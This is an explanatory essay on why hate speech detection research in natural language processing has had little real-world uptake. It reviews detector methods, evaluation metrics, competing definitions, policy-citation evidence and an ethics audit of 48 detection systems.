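# Why hate speech detection research often has little real-world impact, and what the ethics literature recommends

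## How hate speech detection research works and what impact would mean

Hate speech is speech that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a gender. Since the early 2010s, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to analyse and produce human language, have tried to recognise it automatically. They usually build a detector, a program that labels a text as hateful or not, or scores how hateful it is.

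Researchers have written a great deal about hate speech detection. Wong (2024), in *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, counted 6,570 results for "hate speech" in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, in June 2024, and 116,000 on Google Scholar. These counts include papers that only mention the phrase. Still, Parker and Ruths (2023), in *Is hate speech detection the solution the world wants?*, examined computational work on hateful or offensive language in two computer science databases and found that almost 90% of the papers dealt only with automated detection.

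There are far fewer signs of use outside research. According to Wong, Davidson and colleagues' 2017 paper was the most cited, with 2,861 citations on Google Scholar, but it had two in Overton, a database of policy documents from 188 countries. Wong concludes that policy makers and non-profit organisations have hardly engaged with the research. Whether that is right, and why, depends on what detectors do and what would count as impact.

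### From keyword lists to classifiers

Most large platforms forbid hate speech, and enforcing that rule requires people to read posts. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) gives the usual argument for automation, that human moderators and user reports cannot keep up with the volume, so a hateful post has already done harm by the time someone removes it. Public pressure also pushed platforms towards automation, as Laaksonen and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Datafication of Hate*.

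The simplest automatic method flags any post that contains a word on a list. Suppose someone posts "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés", Veldania being an invented country. A filter that looks for slurs would miss this post because it contains none. Adding "Veldanians" to the list would catch it, but would also flag harmless posts that mention Veldanians, such as recipes and football reports. *Hate speech detection* (MacAvaney, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the general trade-off. A short list of slurs raises few false alarms but misses hate in any other wording. Adding words like "trash" catches more hate but raises many false alarms.

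Whether the café post is hateful depends on the whole sentence. Researchers therefore treated the problem as text classification, a standard NLP task in which a program assigns each text to one of a few fixed categories, as a spam filter does. This suited the field because anyone with labelled texts could take part, and two groups could compare detectors on the same fixed set of labelled texts, called a benchmark. But it also left out a good deal, such as who posted the sentence, who read it, and what anybody would do with the label.

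### From a post to a score

Researchers begin by collecting texts. Davidson and colleagues started from Hatebase, a lexicon of derogatory terms, and found about 33,000 Twitter users who had posted some of them. They gathered those users' 85 million tweets and drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a listed term. The café post would have been left out because it contains no such term. It would have had a better chance of being included in another early dataset, for which Waseem and Hovy searched for words related to religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities as well as for slurs. Researchers had given up using keyword lists as detectors, but the lists still influence which texts a detector is trained on.

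Annotators then label the texts. Davidson and colleagues paid crowdworkers to sort tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and dropped tweets on which agreement was too low. Of the remaining tweets, 5% were labelled hate speech and 76% offensive. One annotator might read the café post as a call to exclude people for their nationality, another as a rude opinion about cafés. Such disagreement is common. MacAvaney and colleagues cite a study of German tweets about refugees in which agreement reached at most 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If two out of three annotators call the café post hateful and the researchers keep only the majority label, the software treats the post as hateful and doesn't take the disagreement into account.

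Training turns these labels into a rule. Many early detectors represented a post as a "bag of words", a record of which words and short phrases it contains, without their order. A simple classifier gives each word or phrase a weight, adds up the weights and flags the post if the sum is high enough. During training, the program adjusts the weights until its output matches the annotators' labels as closely as possible. "Cafés" would end up with almost no weight, "keep" with little, and "out of our" perhaps with more. From the late 2010s, researchers moved to models such as BERT, which had already learned from large amounts of general text and represent each word based on the words around it. They then trained these models further on the hate speech labels.

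Finally, the researchers score the finished detector by running it on labelled texts they set aside before training and comparing its labels with the annotators'. Yin and Zubiaga note that this procedure assumes the training texts, the held-out texts and any texts the detector is later used on all come from the same distribution.

### Precision, recall, F1 and prevalence

Imagine that the held-out set has 100 posts and that annotators have labelled ten of them hateful, the café post among them.

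| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not hateful | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. A detector can buy one at the expense of the other by flagging more or fewer posts, so papers often report F1, which is high only when both are:

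F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Many papers also compute F1 for the non-hateful posts, which is 0.97 here, and average the two scores. The resulting "macro-averaged" F1 of 0.85 makes the detector look better than it is, since a third of its flags are wrong. Plain accuracy, the share of all posts labeled correctly, makes it look even better. Accuracy is 94% in this example, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 90%.

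Prevalence is the share of all posts that are hateful, here 10%. On real platforms it is very low. Datasets contain a higher share of hate because a classifier needs examples to learn from. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, annotators marked about 32% of tweets as racist or sexist. This difference matters when reading a benchmark score because precision falls as hate gets rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

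### Writing the rule into a prompt

Large language models have changed the first half of this procedure. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, compares two ways of getting a machine to apply a written policy. In the older method, staff turn the policy into guidelines, annotators use the guidelines to label thousands of posts, and a classifier learns from the labels. If the policy changes, the old data should be relabelled, which is often impractical. In the newer method, a moderator pastes the policy into the model's prompt, adds the café post and asks for a verdict. This requires no training set, but checking that the model has applied the policy as intended still requires posts that people have judged.

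Research has largely moved in this direction. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, 55.4% of which used large language models or other transformers, the family that includes BERT. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) describes one of the models now built for the purpose, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. Neumann and Turk wrote in July that platforms did not yet widely use such models on their own. Meta was already testing enforcement tools built on language models by March and planned to rely less on outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

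When a model is prompted to detect hate speech, the wording of the rule provides guidance that once came from thousands of labelled examples. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) gave three small models from 2022 to 2024 different definitions of hate speech and had them label the same texts. The definition affected the scores, but more detailed definitions helped only some models and datasets. Later models are still sensitive to wording. According to *Case as Judge* (November 2026), minor changes in a policy's wording or layout can alter the decision on an unchanged post.

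### Whose definition

Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions of hate speech from papers, platforms, official documents and chatbots, and broke them down into 14 elements. Nearly all the definitions mention a target and harmful content, but only some mention consequences, or hate expressed through irony or coded language.

Definitions of hate speech vary partly because they serve different purposes. Legislators define it narrowly in criminal law because people can go to prison for breaking it. Companies want to keep their users and can delete whatever they like, so their definitions can be broader. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy and the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008), which sets out what EU member states must criminalize, show how much definitions can differ.

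| | Meta | Council of the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Core wording | "direct attacks against people" | "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" |
| Grounds | Race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religion, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity, serious disease | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin |
| Intent | Not part of the definition, though a clear intention to condemn or reclaim a slur excuses its use | Necessary |
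| Consequence | Removal of the post | Criminal penalty, with a maximum of at least one to three years in prison |
| The café post | Forbidden, as a call for social exclusion | Doubtful: a court would have to find intentional incitement to hatred |

Member states may add further grounds, or punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive, insulting or likely to disturb public order. MacAvaney and colleagues note that in the United States, the First Amendment protects hate speech that does not directly call for violence. Platform rules also change. An earlier version of Meta's policy banned phrases such as "I hate" and "I despise" as expressions of contempt when aimed at a protected group. The current list omits them, so labels that follow the old wording no longer match the rule.

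Researchers have mostly written their own definitions of hate speech. *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 papers that introduced hate speech datasets. Of these, 66% gave a clear definition and 16% checked it against national law. Three papers referred to the rules of the platform the posts came from, and one recommended how others should use its data. A detector trained on a dataset with its own definition may reproduce the annotators' judgements very well without showing whether a post breaks the law or a platform's rules.

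### Four meanings of impact

Uptake means that somebody outside research uses the result, as when a platform installs a detector from a published paper. If the platform then hides the café post, which it would otherwise have left up, the detector has changed a moderation decision. Less hate or harm is a separate outcome and may not follow. The author may repeat the message in other words or on another site, and Veldanians may not feel any more welcome in cafés. Research can also influence policy when a legislator or regulator draws on it in writing a rule, even if no platform installs a detector. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board announced research towards guidance for the industry, and academic findings could influence that guidance.

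Wong's Overton figure counts only policy mentions, which are generally rare for NLP papers. In *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, Zhang (2025) traced outside references to 21,104 papers from the field's three leading conferences. Zhang found 1,223 links from policy documents, about one for every 17 papers, and 20,218 from US patents, nearly one per paper. Two policy mentions are few for a paper with thousands of citations, but most NLP papers have none. Papers on ethics, bias and fairness ranked first among 25 topics in policy documents and last in patents. A company could rely heavily on detection research without this appearing in Overton, or in any public record if it keeps its systems private.

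Evidence about moderation decisions is also easy to mistake for evidence about harm. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports two conflicting accounts of Meta's newer AI systems. In November 2026 Meta said that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and found 10% more violations, while employees said that they miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up. Both accounts are about how Meta handles posts of every kind, and we can't tell from either whether people now see less hate.

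### Who could use a detector

A platform would need a detector that applies the platform's own rules in all its users' languages, and a plan for handling the posts it flags. Parker and Ruths list some of the choices: whether to remove a post at once or send it to a moderator, whether users can appeal, and how to update the system as the definition of hate speech changes. A regulator would be less interested in single posts than in reliable estimates of how much hate speech a platform carries and how much of it the platform misses. A carefully drawn sample may give better estimates than a fast classifier.

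Police need posts that may be crimes under national law, together with the author, the date and the surrounding conversation, because a writer's intent is seldom clear from a single sentence. A charity may want a running feed of posts about one community, so that staff can answer with counterspeech, which means replies that challenge hate or support its targets. Rizwan and colleagues mention one such tool, which Chung and colleagues built in 2021 to monitor and answer anti-Muslim posts on Twitter. Staff at non-governmental organisations used it, so there has been some uptake outside the platforms. Ordinary users might want a filter they can adjust. If their own post is removed, they need a reason they can contest, and MacAvaney and colleagues point out that many classifiers cannot supply one.

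There are four competing explanations for why so little of this seems to happen. Parker and Ruths argue that researchers chose a problem that few people outside computer science had posed. Wong blames weak ethical practice, above all building detectors without involving the communities that hate speech targets. Other critics argue that detectors can harm these communities, for instance by flagging their members' own speech, so the communities have good reason to avoid them. Still others dispute that the research goes unused. They argue that platforms have adopted it, and that the platforms' rules and business decisions determine its effect.

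## The view that research answers a question few others are asking

After about a decade of work on online hate speech, Parker and Ruths, computer scientists at McGill University, concluded that their field, including themselves, was putting too much effort into detection. They argue that finding hateful posts is only one step in dealing with them, and that the organisations with power over online hate are mostly debating the other steps. They don't claim that detectors are useless.

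Raising a detector's F1 from, say, 0.73 to 0.83 does not settle whether a platform that installs it may monitor everyone's posts to catch a few. It also does not settle whether looking for hate speech makes the platform legally responsible for what it finds, or whether that responsibility varies by country.

### Counting papers and reading policies

The finding that almost 90% of papers deal only with detection comes from two databases, AITopics and the Digital Library of the Association for Computing Machinery. Parker and Ruths also checked papers on hate speech at the top computer science conferences and found a share of 89%. The search may have missed work on harassment or moderation that never uses the words "hate speech", so the share could be lower for research on online abuse in general, but it would have to be much lower before most papers did more than detection.

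Parker and Ruths then turned to governments, non-profit organisations and platforms, the groups they thought could do most about online hate. All three publish a great deal on the subject, but most of it only states that the problem exists. Parker and Ruths looked for English-language texts that discussed what to do about it and found 35, including laws, party platforms, policy proposals, company rules and blog posts.

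To compare such different documents, they treated each one as a story with characters and roles. The characters are individuals, non-profits, platforms and governments. There are five roles, and some may be empty in a given document.

| Role | Who fills it | Tumblr's community guidelines | Liberal Party of Canada on online harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain | Whoever causes the harm | Individuals who create hateful content | Platforms, as hosts of hateful content |
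| Victim | Whoever suffers the harm | Nobody | Individuals who encounter hate speech |
| Detector | Whoever finds the hate speech | Individuals, who report it | Nobody |
| Responder | Whoever acts on it | The platform, which removes posts or users | Nobody |
| Governor | Whoever makes and enforces the rules | The platform | The government |

On Tumblr, the post "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés" stays up until another user reports it, and Tumblr then decides what to do under its own rules. In the Liberal Party's text, the government would make the rule and hold the platform responsible for hosting the post. The party does not specify who would find the post or take it down.

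The scheme sometimes requires interpreting what a policy leaves out. Reddit's content policy, for example, doesn't state that Reddit alone decides what counts as hate speech, but Parker and Ruths count Reddit as the governor because the policy mentions nobody else except individual users. That is a fair reading, though Reddit may have had no reason to mention regulators in rules written for its users.

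### What each group wrote about

Governments wrote mainly about responding to hate speech and who should control the response, and little about how to detect it. They left the response itself to platforms and did not assume it meant removing posts. Half wanted platforms to start by monitoring their content. Governments kept control for themselves, for instance by making rules or requiring platforms to report on the hate speech they detect.

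Non-profits concentrated on villains and victims. The victims were individuals. Most of the villains were governments or platforms that violated people's freedoms through surveillance or censorship, and only a minority were people who write hateful posts. In a Human Rights Watch text about Germany's social media law, for example, which the organisation considered flawed, the villain was the government. This may be the most awkward result for detection researchers, because an organisation that worries about surveillance has no reason to welcome a program that can read more posts, and may worry more if the program is more accurate.

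Platforms described how they keep their sites safe, and nearly always presented themselves as mainly responsible for this. Some mentioned automated detection, usually without technical detail. They said more about how users can report a post and what happens afterwards. Every platform in the sample had a way to report posts.

Only the platforms seemed much concerned with finding hate speech. This surprised Parker and Ruths, who had deliberately picked texts that discussed how to reduce it, where detection seemed most likely to come up. They also found a dispute that no detector can resolve. Everyone agreed that platforms should respond to hate speech, but governments and platforms each wanted to decide the response alone.

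### What platforms need and what researchers study

According to Rizwan and colleagues, a survey by Arora and colleagues compared platforms' moderation policies with research on harmful content and found that the two had different priorities. For example, Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024) write in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* that researchers have studied hate speech and toxic language extensively, but that there is much less research on sexually explicit posts and posts about illegal drugs, which platforms also want to find.

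This mismatch supports only part of Parker and Ruths's argument. It is a reason to study more kinds of content, but it is not evidence that platforms have no use for hate speech detectors, because a platform that also needs to find drug sales still needs to find hate speech.

Antypas and colleagues tried to close the gap by basing their categories, which included drugs, self-harm and spam, on the community guidelines of several platforms. At least three annotators labelled each of 8,000 tweets. Following the guidelines, the researchers initially separated hate speech from other attacks, but the annotators agreed so little on this distinction that the two were merged into a single category, "conflictual language", leaving the dataset without a separate label for hate speech. Part of the gap seems to come from rules that are hard to apply to a single tweet, a problem researchers can't solve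 by reading the rules more carefully.

Intent causes similar trouble. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025) reviews detectors and their training data and finds that most ignore the writer's intent, although platforms' policies often refer to it. Instagram, for instance, may allow hateful words if a user shares them to challenge them and makes that clear. An annotator who sees only the words cannot apply this exception. In one of the review's examples, ToxicBERT, a detector from 2020, labels "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. Newer language models can process the earlier conversation along with the post, which should help in such cases. But the review concludes that even the best methods of 2025 could not reliably infer intent from a short text, especially without context.

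The mismatch over intent is real but easy to overstate. TikTok's definition, quoted in the same review, covers content that "intends to or does attack" people, so a post can break the rule regardless of its author's intent.

Researchers have also studied some platforms far more than others. Of the 38 dataset papers that Rizwan and colleagues examined, over half used posts from X, formerly Twitter, though X has about 611 million users and Facebook has about 3 billion. Reddit, YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp each appeared in fewer than 10% of the papers. One likely reason is that Twitter's programming interface let researchers collect tweets in bulk, which few other companies have made so easy.

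### A public question and a popular dataset

In New Zealand, people outside computer science did have a question that a hate speech detector might answer. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. A Royal Commission of Inquiry later recommended bringing hate speech into the country's existing laws, and an independent research group, the Disinformation Project, reported that online hate against LGBTQ+ people was growing. The group relied largely on qualitative accounts, but software might be able to measure the trend.

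In *Stronger Together*, Wong (2025) trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model from 2019, on the field's most cited dataset, by Davidson and colleagues, and ran it on 10,000 New Zealand tweets a month from June 2018 to May 2023. The model found no hate speech. It found offensive language, but the amount fell over the five years and did not rise after the Christchurch attack. Wong then trained a second version that had first processed 50,000 tweets from New Zealand. It flagged some posts as hate speech, but these contained words such as "digger", "staggering" and "bugger", which share strings of letters with slurs in the American training data.

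Someone who looked only at the first graph might have told the government that the problem was shrinking. Wong gives reasons not to trust that graph: few Twitter users share their location, the platform had probably already removed some of the worst posts, and nobody had labelled a sample of the New Zealand tweets to check the output.

Language models have improved since then. *Tending to the Digital Commons* (Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch, 2025), a policy brief on AI and toxic speech, describes significant advances in detection, and a current model would be unlikely to mistake the word "digger" for a slur. But the data would still include only tweets that Twitter had left up, from the few users who share their location. These are problems of study design, and a researcher who started with the question about New Zealand would have run into them before choosing a model.

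### Two citations in Overton

In Wong's earlier comparison, the paper by Davidson and colleagues had 2,861 citations on Google Scholar and two in the policy database Overton. This seems to confirm that policy makers are not interested in this research, though the interpretation depends on how often policy documents cite computer science at all.

Zhang found few policy citations of NLP papers, and the rate is no higher for computer science as a whole. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) matched 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 with the documents that Overton held in June 2020.

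| Field | Share cited at least once in Overton | Average citations among those cited |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.34% | 3.64 |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.72% | 1.89 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.93% | 1.81 |

By this measure, two citations put the paper among the top 1% in mathematics and computer science, and slightly above the average for papers that policy documents cite at all. The comparison makes the paper look somewhat better than it should, because Overton has grown a great deal since 2020 and Davidson and colleagues' paper had seven years to be cited. One would also expect the most cited paper on a matter of public concern to do better than average. Even so, most of the gap between 2,861 and two would exist for almost any successful computer science paper, whatever its topic.

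Overton also covers some groups much better than others. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed the 17.5 million documents it held in June 2025. Governments had published 85.7% of them, intergovernmental organisations 8.0% and think tanks 6.0%. The remaining 0.3% came from non-governmental organisations, document repositories and other sources. A charity could use a detector every day and write about it on its website without affecting the count. Murat and colleagues also found scholarly references in only 7.7% of policy documents. The count would also miss an official who learned about detection from a briefing or a phone call.

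It is even harder to see whether companies or police forces use the research. For example, two of the researchers behind the dataset modelled on platforms' guidelines did the work while at Snap, the company that runs Snapchat. That is a direct link between research and a platform that a search of Overton would miss, although we don't know from it whether Snap used the result.

The Overton figure is therefore decent evidence that governments seldom cite this research, and weak evidence about anyone else.

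### Does silence mean a lack of demand?

Parker and Ruths conclude that there is "virtually no discussion" of automated detection outside computer science, but they base this on only thirty-five texts, fewer than twelve per group on average. All the texts are in English, which leaves out laws and charities' statements that exist only in other languages. Parker and Ruths considered recording what each text recommended, such as using automated detection, which would have tested the claim most directly. They decided that the texts were too far removed from the subject to make this worthwhile, so their scheme shows who is supposed to find hate speech but not how.

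There are counterexamples. ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hate, used computational methods to study white supremacists' speech and how they might adapt it to avoid detection (ADL, 2022). Its summary describes how Facebook and Twitter use machine learning to recognise and remove prohibited posts. Finnish organisations had gone further in 2017 by automatically monitoring candidates' posts during municipal elections, as *The Datafication of Hate* reports. Such discussion has since become easier to find. The policy brief by Bethencourt and colleagues is about detection and automated replies, and in 2026 the Oversight Board published on the use of language models in moderation.

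A bigger difficulty is that people often want automated detection without discussing how it works. When a government tells a platform with millions of users to monitor its content, it is in effect asking for automated detection, because people could not read all the posts. Platforms also have a reason to say little, since explaining exactly how a detector works would help people get around it. Rizwan and colleagues examined the policies of 14 platforms and found automatic moderation at all but three: Telegram, WhatsApp and Gab. Public statements are a poor guide to whether platforms need more academic papers about it.

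Later writers have sometimes cited the study for claims it did not test. In *Stronger Together*, Wong cites it for the claim that non-profits and policy makers seldom use detectors. That may be true, but Parker and Ruths studied what these groups write and did not measure whether they use detectors.

Their text suggests a partial answer. They acknowledge that the silence may reflect different priorities, with non-profits thinking about civil rights and governments about the security of their citizens. But they worry that both seemed to take accurate detection for granted when computer scientists had not achieved it. A legislator who assumes that software can find hate speech reliably may write a rule that platforms can follow only by removing a lot of lawful speech. On this view, whether or not governments secretly want detectors, they and researchers would still be making interdependent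 decisions without talking to each other.

The reply that governments rely on detection without discussing it is a good one, though it changes the claim. If it is right, researchers are working on something that others need, but there is no agreement on whose definition the detector should apply, which mistakes are tolerable, or who reviews the flagged posts. The evidence fits this narrower claim better than the idea that nobody wants detectors.

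### Solutions before methods

Parker and Ruths ask computer scientists to treat hate speech as a problem that needs solutions rather than a task that needs methods. In practice, researchers would first ask other groups which tools they need, if any. Detection could still be part of the solution. In one of their examples, computer scientists and a non-profit use detection to study hate speech in a particular community, then develop counterspeech that works there. In another, computer scientists work with political scientists to study how hate speech changes during an election campaign. In a third, which uses no detectors, researchers help a platform design a moderation system that draws on users' knowledge of their own communities.

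They also want researchers to evaluate impact in the same paper as the method. Researchers who propose a detector would have to examine what happens when people use it, as well as how accurate or fast it is. For the café post, this could mean checking whether moderators remove it sooner, how many harmless posts about Veldania they also remove, and whether Veldanians notice any difference.

Such a requirement would be hard to meet. A doctoral student can download a benchmark in an afternoon but can't install a detector on Facebook, and arranging a study with moderators or a charity may take months. If journals demanded a full field test in every paper, researchers without partners might be unable to publish, and useful technical work could be lost. A small trial with a few moderators would be a more realistic minimum. Parker and Ruths accept that their approach would slow publication, and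 hope that the resulting papers will be more useful.

Parker and Ruths put much of the responsibility on journals and conferences, because researchers write what these will publish. Some venues had already moved in this direction. The call for papers of WOAH (2023), a yearly workshop on online abuse, encouraged non-technical submissions and invited reports from civil society. But it offered those reports a non-archival track, so they would not count as formal publications. Parker and Ruths knew that work of the kind they wanted existed on a small scale, but in ten years they had seen little sign of it spreading.

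Switching from detecting hate speech to responding to it may not be enough, either. Parker and Ruths mention counterspeech as one alternative to removal, and the researchers who first worked on automating it often collaborated with non-governmental organisations. But *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 74 studies, found that more recent projects tend to reuse a few old datasets, often without any input from affected communities.

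## The view that weak ethical practice keeps detectors out of use

Wong sees the missing input from affected communities as part of researchers' wider failure to use an ethical framework when building hate speech detectors. Wong agrees with Parker and Ruths that the field should start from solutions, but blames low uptake more on how researchers work than on the problem they chose.

For example, a researcher might offer a detector to a charity that supports Veldanians. The charity might ask who decided that "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés" is hateful, and whether any of those people were Veldanian. It might also ask whether the training data includes its own members' posts with their names still attached. If the researcher can't answer, the charity may well decline the detector, however high its F1 score.

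Wong checked 48 hate speech systems against a list of ethical principles to see how researchers had behaved, and presented the results in November 2024 at a workshop on NLP for positive impact.

### From medical experiments to tweets

The principles come from medicine. After the Nuremberg trials revealed the atrocities Nazis had committed in the name of medical research, the medical sciences drew up rules for deciding whether an experiment is ethical. Beauchamp and Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* sets out four principles: respect people's right to decide for themselves, do no harm, do good, and be just. Research institutions now have ethics boards that apply criteria like these before an experiment on people can begin.

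Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, explained why NLP had largely avoided ethics review. Ethics boards mostly deal with experiments that directly involve people, and NLP researchers had mostly worked with newspaper articles and novels. Hovy and Spruit searched the ACL Anthology for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results, including a panel discussion and a book review. But researchers had since turned to social media, where the people who wrote the text are alive and can be affected by the results.

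Hovy and Spruit don't discuss hate speech, but several of their concerns apply to detectors:

- **Exclusion.** A model trained on one group's language works less well for others. They cite studies in which NLP models were less accurate for young people and ethnic minorities.
- **Overgeneralisation.** A model may give an answer even when it has little to go on. Hovy and Spruit suggest asking, "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" A detector that is unsure about the café post could leave the decision to a moderator.
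- **Dual use.** Software that decodes slang and hidden messages can also help a censor. Hovy and Spruit thought individual researchers could do little about this without the rest of the field.

NLP researchers did take up ethics. Hovy, Spruit and four colleagues edited the proceedings of the first workshop on ethics in NLP in 2017 (ACL Anthology). Bender's *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology* (2020) credited the 2016 paper with raising awareness. It also recommended data statements, which describe a dataset and the people behind it, but called them "One tool, not a panacea!" *‘Just What do You Think You’re Doing, Dave?’* (2021) proposed a checklist for conference reviewers because it was still unclear what responsible use of data meant in practice.

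The systems in Wong's audit date from 2016 to 2020, when this discussion was just beginning, so Wong is judging them by standards the field had not yet agreed on.

### Three duties and eight principles

Wong uses two frameworks, neither specific to hate speech. The broader one comes from Buhmann and Fieseler (2021), in *Towards a deliberative framework for responsible innovation in artificial intelligence*. In Wong's summary, it gives researchers duties to prevent harm, to do good and to govern. For a detector of anti-Veldanian posts, preventing harm would include not silencing Veldanians by mistake. Doing good would require that Veldanians benefit, and governing would require somebody to look after the system and answer for it.

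Wong links the duty to prevent harm to the medical principles of autonomy and non-maleficence, and the duty to do good to those of beneficence and justice. The duty to govern has no counterpart among the four. Buhmann and Fieseler are especially concerned with opacity, the difficulty of finding out how an AI system works and who is responsible for it. They want developers, civil society and investigative journalists to examine such systems together in public. According to BI Norwegian Business School's *avoiding our worst nightmares of artificial intelligence* (2021), a summary of their work, developers should openly share their technology's shortcomings, but businesses are unlikely to do this well, partly out of self-interest and partly because they know much more than everyone else.

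The more detailed framework is Responsible NLP, a list of eight principles by Behera, Bala and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible natural language processing*. They collected data from 15 people in senior positions in various industries, whom they found by snowball sampling, in which participants refer others. Wong describes the participants as NLP researchers in health, finance, retail and e-commerce, and reports that they found the framework suitable for ethical decisions. This is some reason to think that companies could work with the framework, but it is not evidence that a charity would be more likely to adopt a detector that follows it.

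Wong adapts the principles to hate speech roughly as follows.

| Principle | What it asks of a hate speech dataset |
|---|---|
| Human-centred values | People from the targeted community take part in collecting and labelling the posts |
| Transparency | The researchers disclose their decisions, possible biases and who the annotators were, including whether they belong to the targeted group |
| Well-being | The researchers explain who will benefit and avoid causing harm |
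| Privacy and security | Nobody can identify individuals from the data, which the researchers store securely |
| Reliability | The researchers publish their code, data and scores so that others can repeat the work |
| Fairness | The researchers test for social bias, and communities can use the result without programming skills |
| Interrogation | People have a practical way to challenge the system |
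| Accountability | People oversee the work, for instance through an ethics board or participatory design, in which the people a tool is meant to serve share in decisions about it |

Some of these recommendations would take little effort to follow. For example, a researcher can describe the annotators in a paragraph. Participatory design is much more demanding, because researchers have to find Veldanians who have time to take part and be willing to change the project if those participants dislike it.

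### What the audit found

Wong examined only the training data of the 48 systems from an earlier review by Jahan and Oussalah. Wong used published papers and public data repositories to rate every principle for each system as "met" (good evidence), "partly met" (some evidence) or "not met" (no evidence).

The systems did best on reliability, which 81.3% met and the rest partly met. They did worst on accountability, which none met fully and 46 of the 48 (95.8%) did not meet at all. Just over half met the principle of interrogation. The privacy and security principle was met by 39.6% and not met by 16.7%, including the dataset by Davidson and colleagues.

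Wong credits only one project, CONAN, with building its system together with affected communities. CONAN is a dataset of counterspeech that Chung and colleagues published in 2019. It accounts for two of the 48 systems, the only two to receive even partial credit for accountability.

By this account, researchers usually documented their work well enough for other researchers, but few could show any oversight by an ethics board or by the people they hoped to help. Peer review probably explains some of the difference, as Wong suggests for reliability, because reviewers who want a detector's scores will ask for them but may not ask whether any Veldanians had a say in the research.

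### Which principle is number six?

Wong's results for the other four principles are harder to report because Wong refers to the principles by number, and the names attached to those numbers differ between the paper's definitions and its results.

| No. | Name in the definitions | Name in the results | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-centred values | Well-being | 4.2% | 68.8% | 27.1% |
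| 2 | Transparency | Human-centred values | 6.3% | 58.3% | 35.4% |
| 3 | Well-being | Fairness | 0.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 4 | Privacy and security | Privacy and security | 39.6% | 43.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 | Reliability | Reliability | 81.3% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| 6 | Fairness | Fairness | 2.1% | 33.3% | 64.6% |
| 7 | Interrogation | Interrogation | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| 8 | Accountability | Accountability | 0.0% | 4.2% | 95.8% |

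Fairness appears twice in the results and transparency is missing. In the discussion, Wong calls number 6 transparency, and at one point reliability. Only numbers 4, 5, 7 and 8 keep the same names throughout.

The ratings probably follow the order in Wong's ethics statement at the end of the paper, where number 3 is fairness and number 6 is transparency. A very similar list, the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), uses the same order. The scores also fit this reading, because the only full mark under number 6 went to an Indonesian dataset by Alfina and colleagues, the one system that Wong says provided both disclosures and detailed profiles of its annotators. This is still an inference, and anyone who cites the audit as showing that 64.6% of systems failed on fairness may well be citing the figure for transparency.

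Even then, number 3 remains unclear. In the results, Wong writes that a third of the systems met it by discussing possible biases, limitations or problems with the data, but the table lists them as partly meeting it. In what seems to be the matching part of the discussion, Wong attributes the low marks to affected communities being unable to access the systems. A dataset could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. Wong also gave 46 of the 48 systems the same rating under number 3 as under number 6, so the two columns hardly measure separate things.

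Wong also makes smaller slips that change very little. The share of systems that partly met principle 2 is 56.3% in the text and 58.3% in the table; the individual ratings add up to 58.3%. The main text mentions 38 publications, but the abstract and appendix both give 37. It matters slightly more that some publications are counted two or three times because they produced several datasets, so the percentages don't describe how many research teams followed each principle.

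### What a good rating means

Some of the ratings are also more generous than the names of the principles suggest. Wong counted interrogation as met if a dataset was listed on Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to code and data, or was part of a shared task, in which several teams test their detectors on the same data. Both help researchers find mistakes. But under the Australian Government's version of this principle, contestability, people should have a timely process for challenging a system that significantly affects them. A shared task doesn't give someone whose joke about Veldanian food was removed a way to challenge the removal. Few of the 48 systems would probably meet the government's version.

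Other ratings may be too strict. Wong judged accountability from published documents, and a researcher can obtain an ethics board's approval without mentioning it in a paper. Wong found no evidence of oversight for 95.8% of systems, so the share without any oversight could be lower.

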